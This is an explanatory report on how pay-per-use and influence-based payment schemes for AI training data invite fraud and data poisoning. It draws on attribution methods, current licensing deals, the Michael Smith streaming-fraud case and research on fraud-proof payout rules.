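# How pay-per-use schemes for training data invite manipulation and data poisoning

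## What does it mean to pay for training data by use or by influence?

Companies train AI models on very large collections of text, music, images and code, most of which other people made. For a long time, developers took this material from the web without paying. Lawsuits by authors, publishers and record companies have since made licences more attractive, and every licence needs a way to set a price. In this report, contributors are the people and companies that supply training data for money, and the developer is the company that trains the model and pays them.

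The simplest arrangement is a flat fee, where the developer pays an agreed sum, once or every year, regardless of what happens to the data afterwards. Under pay-per-use, a contributor's income depends on a count of how often an AI system or its users play, retrieve, cite or otherwise use an item. Payment by influence depends on an estimate of how much a contributor's data changed the model or its outputs. This can only be estimated because a model learns patterns from all its training data at once and contains no record of which songs or articles led to a given answer.

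Pay-per-use and payment by influence appeal to contributors because, like royalties, they let income grow with the developer's business. But both also give contributors a reason to inflate the measure of use or influence instead of improving the data. Streaming services and advertisers have had this problem for years. In 2024, for example, US prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith with using bots to play his songs and collect royalties. A contributor who alters training data to raise its score also changes what the model learns, whereas a bot that plays a song leaves the song unchanged. Supplying data that makes a model worse, or makes it behave as the supplier wants, is called data poisoning.

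### What triggers a payment

Web publishers already encounter several versions of these arrangements. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises four described in a November 2026 guide by Prebid, an organisation best known for its open-source advertising auction software. In a direct deal, the AI company pays a publisher under a negotiated contract. The guide's example is OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Under pay per access, the AI company pays each time its crawler (the program that collects web pages) fetches a page. Under pay per use, it pays for a particular permitted use, such as summarising the page. In a revenue share, an AI company divides part of a product's income among publishers according to its own measure of each one's contribution.

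Under a charge per fetch, a crawler's operator pays once for a page it stores, even if the copy then feeds thousands of answers. A charge per answer would capture the value of that reuse, but the publisher can't see how often someone else's chatbot uses the page, while it can check fetches in its own server logs.

### How to estimate influence

Data attribution methods assign credit for a model's behaviour to items in its training data. The number a method gives an item or contributor is called an attribution score. Most of these methods compare the actual model with a hypothetical one trained without the data in question.

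Write v(S) for how well a model performs after training on the data of a group S of contributors. Performance can mean a test score or, for a single generated song, how probable the model makes that song. The leave-one-out value of contributor i is what the full group N loses when i leaves:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

To compute this exactly, the developer has to retrain the model once for every contributor, or once for every song if each song needs its own score. The method also fails when two contributors supply the same material. When one copy is removed, the model still learns from the other, so both owners score zero.

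The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with copies more sensibly. Let the contributors join one at a time, and note how much each one adds on arrival. Contributor i's Shapley value is the average of those additions over all the orders in which n contributors could join:

Shapley(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ [ v(P + i) − v(P) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and P stands for the contributors who come before i in each order.

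Paying by influence can divide money very differently from paying by count. Suppose a developer sets aside a royalty pool of 1,000 for three contributors. A is a news agency, B is a website that republishes A's stories word for word, and C is an archive of court records. Last month the developer's chatbot retrieved pages from A 250 times, from B 600 times and from C 150 times. If the developer divides the pool in proportion to these counts, A receives 250, B 600 and C 150.

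For the Shapley rule, suppose that an untrained model scores zero on a test and a model trained on A's data scores 60. Training on B's data, or on both A's and B's, also gives 60, since A and B have the same news stories. Training on C's data alone gives 10, and adding either copy of the news stories to C's data gives 100.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
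| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 30 |

The Shapley rule pays A and B 350 each and C 300. Leave-one-out would have given the entire pool to C. The court records earn twice as much as they did under the count, because the model depends on them even though few questions lead to them. B no longer earns more than A for being the more popular copy. But B still receives 350 without having written anything. If it had never signed up, A would have received 750 and C 250.

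Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because they require a trained model for every possible group of contributors. That means eight models for three contributors and more than a million for twenty.

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate, from the finished model, what would happen to an output y if training item i had slightly more or less weight:

I(i, y) ≈ −g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

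Here g(i) is the gradient of the training error on item i, the direction of parameter change that raises that error fastest, and g(y) is the matching gradient for the output's score. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the training error curves for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that table has a billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it.

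TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the problem smaller. It uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, φ:

TRAK(i, y) = φ(y)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) × (1 − pᵢ)

Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training items, and pᵢ is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct answer on item i, so an item that the model already predicts confidently gets little weight. The remaining computation is roughly one gradient per training item and the inversion of a matrix of manageable size. Users usually average the result over several trained models to reduce noise.

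In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested the accuracy of influence scores that take little compute. They used TRAK and a related method, LoGra, on two models that write music as sequences of notes. They removed random batches of training pieces, retrained the models, and compared the actual change in output with the change the scores predicted. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, TRAK reached 0.30 on a model trained on 5,000 classical pieces and 0.37 on one trained on 28,000 pop transcriptions. LoGra reached 0.35 and 0.41. The researchers consider this good enough to make royalties feasible. The scores are far better than chance, but royalties based on them will also partly reward their errors.

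### Royalties on paper

*Computational Copyright* proposes a system modelled on YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and sends the revenue to the music's owners. An AI music service would pool its income from subscriptions, advertising and licence fees. It would then estimate how much each training song contributed to each generated song, and multiply that by how much people played or licensed the generated song. A contributor's payment would therefore depend on both influence and use.

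Comparing how songs sound is simpler than estimating their influence on a model, but it is a poor substitute. Deng and colleagues tested three automatic similarity measures against retraining and found correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. The measures agreed with attribution on the few most influential songs. Below that level, some songs influenced the model without sounding much like its output, so a scheme that paid for resemblance would have missed them.

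Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, built their proposal on the Shapley value. Their v(S) is the logarithm of how much more probable a given output becomes when the model trains on the data of group S as well as on public-domain material. Each copyright owner then receives a share of the revenue from that output:

share(i) = Shapley(i) / sum of all owners' Shapley values

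Negative values count as zero. If a user paid one dollar for a picture, the developer would keep some of it to cover its own costs, and the owners would split the rest according to these shares. In tests with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, the largest share went to the painter whose style the output resembled. For text in the style of medical abstracts, a collection of medical abstracts scored highest, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings scored below zero.

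When the output had no link to any owner's work, the shares were nearly equal. The researchers treat this as a sign of fairness, but it also means an owner can collect money on such outputs just by being on the list.

Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a few large data owners, because random variation in training makes very small owners' scores unreliable. They suggest computing shares for a sample of transactions and scaling up the results, and they point to newer methods that estimate Shapley values during a single training run.

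Another response to unreliable small scores is to pay only the k most influential items for each output, known as top-k compensation. Under this rule a contributor's share is

share = (number of top-k places held) / (k × number of outputs)

If each of 100 outputs has ten paid places, a contributor whose items fill 30 of the 1,000 places receives 3% of the money. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) formalised this version before showing that contributors could attack it. This team shares two surnames with the one above, but no members. The rule turns a gradual score into an all-or-nothing payment, so an item in eleventh place earns nothing, but a very small rise in its score can earn it a full payment.

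The size of k also determines how many people have anything to gain. When Deng and colleagues simulated payments for 500 generated songs, the top 1% of training items received 60% of the money if only one item per song was paid. With 500 paid items per song, the top 1% received 2.6% under an equal split and 10.8% if payments fell with rank, so that second place earned half as much as first and third place a third as much. Splitting the money in proportion to the scores gave a result close to that of the equal split.

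### What operating schemes count in late 2026

No scheme now in operation has publicly committed to a Shapley formula. Most count something simpler, and several keep the calculation private.

The simplest way to measure use is to count how often crawlers fetch a page. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, lets publishers charge crawlers at least $0.001 per page through Pay Per Crawl. At that price, a million fetches bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its cut. According to the guide that Rijo summarised, the product is still in closed beta, and Cloudflare hasn't published the size of its cut or the names of the crawlers that pay.

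Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives websites a standard machine-readable way to state such terms. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) has separate payment types for each crawl, each use in training and each time that content "contributes to an AI-generated output". The RSL Standard website calls this last type pay-per-inference. A licence can also require the AI company to report individual events, such as citations. However, a website that asks for payment per output still needs a buyer to accept its offer, and the specification's definition of this payment type doesn't include a way to determine whether a page contributed.

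In November 2026, the organisation behind RSL, which is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective, signed Yahoo as its first licensee (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo pays a blanket fee that rises with revenue, and publishers are paid according to how Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout, uses their content. The amount is secret. The collective's co-founder Doug Leeds compared the model to Spotify but said the collective had needed its own rules for dividing the fee because web content varies more than songs do.

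Google is the largest search service to pay in this way. Its AI contribution pilot covers about 100 publishers and is described by Rijo (2026) in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*. A page earns money only if it contributes significantly while the model is writing an answer. Pages that only confirm a fact earn nothing, nor do links that Google adds afterwards. One early participant makes more than $1 million a year, while several small sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. Google has not told publishers the formula, and some say they have no idea how it calculates the amounts. This secrecy makes the measure harder to game, but it also prevents honest publishers from checking their payments.

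ProRata sells publishers an answer engine, Gist Answers, that draws on their articles. Five large publishers joined the rollout of an updated version in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Tap 'Q&A Economy,' Deploy Ad-Supported Answer Engines* (2026). ProRata has not published a formula for dividing money among sources.

Payment by influence has gone furthest in music. STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sells AI companies a licence that covers both training and output. The companies must hire an approved attribution provider to work out which recordings influenced the generated music "and to what extent", according to STIM's *License for AI services*. STIM divides the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, so a catalogue earns more by having more works in it, whatever their quality. It divides the payment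 for generated music by attribution where the results are reliable, and otherwise by analogy with how the AI service used the works in training.

STIM sounds less confident about the attribution technology than its partners do. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, from CISAC, the international federation of societies like STIM, presented the attribution as neutral and said that it could trace each output to the works behind it. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and asks licensees for monthly analyses so that it can learn how well it works. The technology's neutrality also became less obvious in June 2026, when Warner Music Group, one of the largest owners of recorded music, bought STIM's preferred provider, a start-up called Sureel, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*.

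Sureel's main rival, Musical AI, estimates what percentage of a generated recording comes from each licensed source, according to the trade site AI Musicpreneur. In July 2026 the Canadian royalty society SOCAN approved it as an attribution partner. Musical AI's reports "can feed into licensing and royalty calculations", according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). They may not yet determine anyone's royalties, since the headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) describes payment as eventual.

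Some offers to musicians don't state the basis of payment. Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming* found no public rate, revenue percentage, accounting schedule or audit procedure for the distributor Symphonic's AI licensing programme. The announcement did not specify whether the money would come from an upfront fee or a calculation per output. Symphonic signed another deal in November 2026 with the AI company Sonilo, and Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) still listed royalties among the open questions.

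Other companies avoid influence scores. LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide divide money by each contributor's share of the training dataset, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*. In remarks to IEEE Spectrum that Jaybirdcom reproduced, SourceAudio's president, Drew Silverstein, called attribution "flawed in AI" and said he preferred an agreed price at the point of training. GEMA's *Two components* describes the German society's proposal for a licence fee of 30% of an AI provider's net income. The fee would set the size of the pool but not how to divide it.

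### When cheating pays

Under all these measures, cheating is profitable as long as one more unit of the measured signal earns more than it costs to fake. That cost includes the work involved and the risk of losing money or being prosecuted if caught.

Where the developer pays a fixed price per use, the comparison is simple: a contributor who can fake a use for less than the price makes a profit every time. A fixed pool behaves differently, because each fake also enlarges the total by which the developer divides the money. If a contributor has u counted uses, everyone else together has w, and the pool is P, then one more use earns about

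P × w / (u + w)²

In the example above, B's first fake retrieval would earn 0.40, but after 1,000 fakes the next would earn only 0.10. If each fake costs 0.10, B should stop at about that point, having spent 100 to raise its payment from 600 to 800. Its manipulation gain, which is the payment after cheating divided by the honest payment, would be 1.33. C, the smallest contributor, would earn 0.85 from its first fake, so the return per fake in a pool is largest for those with the smallest honest share. Under a fixed price the developer pays for the fraud, whereas under a pool the developer pays 1,000 in any case and B's extra 200 is taken from the payments to A and C.

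A contributor can fake the first signal, use, by having bots or hired people play songs or ask questions that lead to particular pages.

Contributors can also exploit some payment rules by using sybils, which are false identities run by a single party, because these rules pay more to two names than to one. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) worked out when extra names are worth their cost in a simple case where the data has value only if everyone takes part. With two contributors and a pool of 1,000, a Shapley rule pays each of them 500. If one of them can split its data so that every part remains essential, a second name adds 167 to its income, a third adds 83 and a fourth adds 50. If each additional name costs 60, a cheat would stop at three names. Identity checks that raise this cost can therefore reduce the number of sybils even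 if they never detect any.

Finally, a contributor can copy, pad or alter its data to raise its score. Top-k compensation makes this attractive to anyone whose items rank just below the last paid place. Wang and colleagues assumed honest owners in their Shapley scheme, but they noted that an owner might inflate its contribution by adding AI-generated images or images it does not own. The developer would then pay for those images and train its model on them.

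## How does fraud on music streaming services work, and how common is it?

Music streaming is the closest precedent for paying contributors by use. A service such as Spotify or Deezer puts a percentage of its revenue into royalty pools and divides them by each rights holder's share of all plays. Every play earns two royalties, one for the recording and one for the composition. Most independent musicians reach the services through a distributor, a company that uploads recordings to many services at once and passes the royalties back. Distributors accept music from almost anyone who signs up, and almost anyone can pay for a subscription, so the same person can upload songs and play them as a subscriber.

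### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, played both roles from 2017 to 2024. In the 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors reconstructed his method largely from his emails.

Smith began by buying email addresses in bulk, often under invented names, and paying helpers in the US and abroad to register them as subscribers to services including Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per user, and in 2017 he reminded a helper to make every family member over 18. He paid for the subscriptions with debit cards from a company that supplies them to employers, claiming that his invented subscribers were his employees. Between about 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million of his royalties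 towards these cards.

The accounts ran on rented virtual computers, with several browser tabs playing music at once. Small programs called macros kept the songs going, and virtual private networks hid that Smith was running every account from his home.

On 20 October 2017, Smith emailed himself a forecast. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, and each of them ran 20 bots. He reckoned that a bot could play about 636 songs a day and that a play earned half a cent on average:

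52 cloud accounts × 20 bots = 1,040 bots

1,040 bots × 636 plays = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 plays × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

$3,307.20 × 365 days = $1,207,128 a year

A bot that plays 636 songs in 24 hours has to start a new one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds. Each bot would have earned about $95 a month, far more than its subscription cost, because the pools paid for plays regardless of how much each account had paid in.

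These numbers were only a forecast, but they turned out to be realistic. In June 2019 Smith told his partners that the fake streams were earning about $110,000 a month, compared with $99,216 in the forecast. According to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), his bots generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, which is about four times the daily rate he had planned in 2017.

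Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. If his 1,040 bots had all played the same unknown song, it would have collected 241 million plays in a year, as many as an international hit. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in May 2019. The same plays spread over 100,000 songs come to fewer than seven a day per song, so each looks like a song by an ordinary unknown musician.

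His own catalogue was far too small for this. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue, and then offered other musicians fake streams in return for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough material. Companies still sell bot plays to musicians as a way to build their brand, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

In 2018 Smith started working with the chief executive of an AI music company. Under a contract from February 2019, the company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, which Smith would own outright, and would receive $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming income, whichever was more. At the minimum payment, each song cost between 20 cents and $2. The executive called the product "instant music" in an email. The audio files typically had names made of random letters and numbers, which Smith replaced with randomly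 generated song titles and artist names. The titles included "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyme Bedewing", and the artists included Calm Baseball and Camel Edible.

Smith eventually had hundreds of thousands of these songs. In February 2024 he boasted that his music had generated more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per stream.

Companies had become suspicious long before that. In March 2018 a distributor told Smith that one of his songs matched the usual pattern of streaming abuse. He denied any fraud and asked the distributor to release it anyway. That October, after reports from several services, the distributor said it would remove all his releases. In March 2019 one of the streaming services reached the same conclusion and told a different distributor. Smith demanded proof, accused the service of slander and asked it to reinstate his music.

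The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a US non-profit that collects one kind of songwriting royalty from streaming services, halted Smith's payments in March and April 2023, five years after the first warning. His representatives assured the collective that he had written the songs himself and that his promoters also worked for the major record labels. The same month the collective confronted him, Smith promised yet another distributor that he would not engage in streaming fraud. After each earlier warning, he had still been able to get music onto the services through someone else.

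Prosecutors charged Smith in 2024 and said he had taken more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (McNamara, 2026, *US Man Pleads Guilty to $8M AI-Driven Streaming Fraud*). At the time, Complex's *Feds Secure First-Ever Streaming Fraud Conviction in $8M AI Music Scheme* reported an expected sentence of 46 to 57 months.

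Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith's conviction was the first for streaming fraud in the US, although Danish authorities had already prosecuted a case, as Cooke reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

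Smith's royalties came out of money that the services would otherwise have paid to other musicians, though each of them lost too little to notice. Spotify alone paid out about $10 billion in 2024, more than a thousand times what Smith forfeited for seven years of fraud. His lawyers had asked for no prison time, partly on the grounds that the scheme didn't really affect any artists or songwriters, which is close to true for any single artist.

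### When the listeners are real

Fake plays can also come from real accounts. In March 2014 the American funk band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify* on Spotify, an album of ten silent tracks. Each track lasted just over 30 seconds, because Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds. The band asked its fans to leave the album on repeat while they slept, and promised to use the royalties for a tour with free admission.

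*Sleepify*'s tracks were 32 seconds long, so a fan who played them through eight hours of sleep would produce 900 plays, worth $4.50 at half a cent each. By Smith's forecast, one of his bots would have earned only $3.18 in a day. Spotify removed *Sleepify* within two months, after it had earned roughly $20,000.

The accounts in this case belonged to real subscribers who wanted the band to have the money, but nobody was listening. One of Smith's distributors defined streaming manipulation as creating plays, "by human or non-human means", that do not represent genuine listening. *Sleepify* would fall under that definition, though a search for fake subscribers would not have detected it. But the method was hard to use in secret, because the band had to tell thousands of fans what to do.

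Some fraudsters attract real listeners by lying about who made the music. They upload a track through a distributor under an established artist's name, the streaming service places it on that artist's page, and the impostor collects the royalties when fans play it. In 2025 the BBC reported that the English folk singer Emily Portman had learned from fans about a new album under her name, *Orca*, which she had not made and which appeared to be AI-generated. That summer 404 Media found a new AI-generated song on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989.

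An impostor posing as a known artist doesn't need bots, because the artist's reputation attracts real listeners. Their plays would pass a test for fake streams, so counts of fake streams leave out this way of diverting royalties.

### How much of streaming is fraudulent

The broadest public measurement comes from the Centre national de la musique (CNM), a French public body that supports the music industry. Its study, published in January 2023, used data on listening in France in 2021 from Spotify, Deezer, Qobuz, distributors and record companies. The CNM found between 1 and 3 billion fake streams, or 1% to 3% of the total. On Spotify and Deezer, more than 80% of the fake streams were of tracks outside the 10,000 most popular.

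The CNM had to rely on the services' own detection methods, so its result is a minimum. Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube did not provide the data it needed.

Deezer (2026) has since reported a much higher figure, saying in a January statement that fraud made up 8% of all streams across its catalogue in 2025. Some of the difference from the CNM's result may come from better detection, and some from Deezer's listeners outside France, so comparing the two figures doesn't reveal how fast fraud has grown. Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from royalty payments, so the 8% covers only streams it refused to pay for and leaves out an unknown number of fake streams that it missed.

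Deezer also tracks how much of its new music is fully AI-generated. The share has grown about fivefold since it began counting, according to figures in The Next Web (2026), Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* and Deezer's own statements:

| Month | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
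| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | more than 50% at peak |

News reports described the last figure as the share for the whole of June, but the notes to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) refer to "peak days". Either way, AI uploads have probably continued to rise. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, and its spokesperson Wendel announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that its total had passed 42 million by mid-October 2026. AI uploads have therefore averaged about 100,000 a day since January, unless Deezer also found some of the tracks in its older catalogue.

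People play very little AI-generated music on Deezer. It accounts for between 1% and 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. News reports often omit "up to", but Deezer said in its January statement that the percentage varied by month, so 85% describes the worst month or months, not the whole year. Earlier in 2025, when AI-generated tracks made up only about 0.5% of streams, the company had put the figure at up to 70%.

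These percentages are easy to confuse with the 8% for the whole catalogue. Suppose AI-generated tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, the highest figures that Deezer gives. Fake plays of AI music would then be

0.03 × 0.85 = 2.55% of all streams

This is less than a third of the 8% of streams Deezer found to be fraudulent. If AI-generated tracks had only 1% of streams, they would account for about a tenth of the fraudulent ones. Most of the fraud Deezer detected in 2025 therefore involved music it had not identified as fully AI-generated. AI has made Smith's method cheaper, but many people who buy fake plays evidently use them to promote ordinary recordings.

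Deezer concludes from the 85% figure that people upload AI-generated music mainly to commit fraud. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. This reduces genuine listening, so fake plays make up a larger share of the tracks' total plays.

Some people choose to listen to AI-generated tracks, or at least save them. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. Many AI-generated uploads may get no plays, and it is hard to tell why someone uploaded a track that nobody plays. Deezer now plans to delete AI-generated tracks that nobody has streamed for six months.

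Deezer has a commercial interest in these figures because it has sold its AI detector to other companies since January 2026. The 85% figure depends on both that detector and a separate judgement that a play is fake, but Deezer's announcements give error rates only for the detector. Still, Deezer counts actual plays on its own service, so its figures are more informative than most of the larger numbers in circulation.

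Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection to the music industry, has estimated that at least 10% of all streams are fraudulent and that they divert about $2 billion a year. The 10% figure is close to Deezer's 8%, so it may well be right. But outsiders can't check the calculation, and Beatdapp benefits if potential customers believe fraud is widespread.

Other well-known figures don't measure fraudulent listening. Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months, which the US law firm Venable (2026) cites as evidence that generative AI has changed the incentives on streaming services. This figure counts the tracks removed, not how often people or bots played them. Deezer also repeats a forecast by CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. The forecast covers how generative AI could affect creators' income, including through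 competition from AI-generated music, but not streaming by bots.

### What Smith needed

Smith's fraud depended on cheap songs, cheap accounts and a common pool of money. A scheme that pays for training data could easily have all three.

Generated text and images cost even less to make than Smith's songs did. How much they could earn depends on what the scheme counts. AI-generated tracks now make up about half of Deezer's uploads on peak days but get at most 3% of its streams, so dividing money by plays gives them little. Paying every new track the same amount would give them about half of the money. STIM's equal payments for training therefore reward mass production, even without bots, unless STIM excludes AI-generated works.

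Where payment depends on use, a cheat also needs accounts to generate that use. Smith had to buy subscriptions, but many chatbots and AI search engines have free versions. A cheat would struggle to join Google's pilot under an invented name because the pilot is so small, but anyone can ask questions that lead to its publishers' pages.

A common pool also weakens a company's incentive to look for fraud, because the losses fall on the other contributors. Smith even paid the streaming services for his bots' accounts. An AI company that pays a blanket fee, as Yahoo does, might lose its publishers' trust if fraud became common, but the publishers would have to rely on the company to investigate, since they can't see the accounts behind the queries.

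## Does changing the payout formula remove the reason to cheat?

Smith's bots were profitable because each drew far more from the royalty pools than its subscription added. Whether a bot can do this depends on the formula for dividing the money, which a service could change.

Most music services use the pro-rata rule, which divides the whole pool by each artist's share of all plays. The main alternative is the user-centric rule, which divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that this subscriber played. Suppose that m subscribers each pay a fee f, and that the service passes on a fraction β of it. If subscriber j plays artist i t(i, j) times and plays T(j) tracks in total, artist i receives

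pro-rata(i) = β × f × m × Σ t(i, j) / Σ T(j)

user-centric(i) = β × f × Σ [ t(i, j) / T(j) ]

where each sum runs over all subscribers. If everyone plays the same number of tracks, the two rules pay the same. Otherwise, pro-rata gives people who play a lot of music more influence over where the money goes, and a bot can play more than anyone.

Suppose 1,000 listeners each pay 10 a month and play 500 tracks, and the service shares out 70% of the fees. A fraudster then opens one more account, pays 10 for it, and has a bot play 15,000 tracks by an invented artist. The pool is now 1,001 × 10 × 0.7 = 7,007, and the invented artist collects

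pro-rata: 7,007 × 15,000 / 515,000 = 204.09

user-centric: 7 × 15,000 / 15,000 = 7.00

Under pro-rata, the fraudster profits by 194, and the real artists lose 197 of the 7,000 they would otherwise have shared. Under the user-centric rule, the fraudster loses 3 on every account and the real artists lose nothing. Playing more tracks doesn't help the fraudster, because each account can't return more than 70% of its own fee.

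The user-centric rule also limits how much real fans can earn for an artist by playing the same music repeatedly. If one of the 1,000 listeners also played Vulfpeck's silent album every night, that would add about 27,000 plays a month. The band would collect 359 from this fan's plays under pro-rata but only 6.87 under the user-centric rule, which would leave 13 cents for the fan's other favourite artists to share.

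### Rules that make bots unprofitable

In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023), the economists Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero call a rule click-fraud-proof if a change in one subscriber's listening can never change an artist's income by more than one subscription fee. The pro-rata rule fails this test, but the user-centric rule passes because a subscriber can at most move one whole fee from one artist to another.

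Their definition applies to one artist at a time, so it could miss a fraudster who collects a little under each of a thousand names. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter requirements that apply to any group of artists. A payout rule is fraud-proof if adding fake accounts never raises the group's income by more than the fees for those accounts. A rule that meets this requirement for one fake account also meets it for any number, so large bot farms need no separate analysis.

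A rule is bribery-proof if the same limit applies when existing subscribers change what they play. This requirement targets streaming farms, where a cheat pays real people's subscription fees in return for control over what they play. A rule is sybil-proof if artists can't gain by splitting into several names or merging into one while each listener's total plays of them stay the same.

Besides pro-rata and user-centric, Ghosh and colleagues tested an equal split, which divides a subscriber's fee equally among the artists the subscriber played at least once. They also proposed their own rule, ScaledUserProp. The last column below applies each rule to the bot in the example.

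| Rule | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof | Bot's artist collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | no | no | yes | 204 |
| User-centric | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| Equal split | yes | yes | no | 7 |
| ScaledUserProp | yes | yes | yes | 10 |

Pro-rata is sybil-proof because only the total number of plays matters. Smith's many artist names helped him avoid attention, but they didn't earn him any more per play. The equal split isn't sybil-proof because it divides each subscriber's money by the number of artist names played. If a subscriber plays two artists, each receives half of the 7, or 3.50. If one of them releases songs under two names and the subscriber plays both, that artist receives two thirds, or 4.67, which is 1.33 times the honest payment.

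These results assume that the service can't tell a fake account from a real one, so a fraud-proof rule works even if detection fails completely. This matters because Ghosh and colleagues also showed that detection under pro-rata can be very hard. They considered a service that searches for the group of at most k artists who would gain most from some set of accounts, after subtracting those accounts' fees. Looking for heavy listeners isn't enough, because some real people play music all day, and checking artists one at a time can miss a fraudster who spreads the plays over several names.

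They proved that this search is NP-hard, which means that, as far as anyone knows, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Among 100,000 artists there are more than 10⁴³ possible groups of ten, too many to check. But the proof is about the hardest cases, and real fraud may be much easier to find, as Smith's early trouble with distributors suggests. Even a perfect search could flag honest artists with a few devoted fans, since their plays can look like fraud.

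Fraud-proof rules pay very different amounts for different plays. In the example, a play by an ordinary listener earns 1.4 cents under the user-centric rule, but if someone played only ten tracks in a month, each play would earn 70 cents. Musicians who think of their income as a rate per stream may find this hard to accept.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that no fraud-proof or bribery-proof rule can put a fixed limit on these differences. To see why, suppose that a rule never paid one artist more than twice as much per play as another. The worst case for the bot would be that its plays earned half as much as everyone else's, and it would then collect

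7,007 × 15,000 / (15,000 + 2 × 500,000) = 103.55

This is still ten times the bot's fee. With enough plays, the bot could take almost the whole pool, and a limit of a hundred to one would only mean it needed more plays.

ScaledUserProp is designed to keep the differences small. It starts with one price per play for everyone but caps what each subscriber's plays can earn at that subscriber's fee. The service sets the price so that total payouts equal 70% of all fees. In the example, the price is 1.3994 cents, and each ordinary listener's 500 plays earn 6.997. The bot's 15,000 plays would earn 210 at that price, but the cap limits them to 10. The service therefore keeps nothing from the bot's fee and slightly more than usual from everyone else's.

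The limit takes effect at about 715 plays a month, which is also where a bot would start to profit under pro-rata. If nobody plays more than that, ScaledUserProp and pro-rata pay the same.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the fraud-proof rules on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, covering 27 billion plays. ScaledUserProp produced the smallest differences in pay per play unless the service passed on nearly all of its income, and the equal split produced the largest. But ScaledUserProp deters fake plays less than the user-centric rule does. A bot loses 3 a month under the user-centric rule and breaks even under ScaledUserProp, so someone who wants fake plays for another reason, such as a higher place in the charts, could get them for free.

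### When the cheat doesn't pay the fee

Both fraud-proofness and bribery-proofness compare a cheat's income with full subscription fees. If the cheat gets control of an account for less, fraud can be profitable even under the user-centric rule. For example, a subscriber who has stopped listening might accept 3 a month to let the cheat use the account, and that use would earn the cheat 7.

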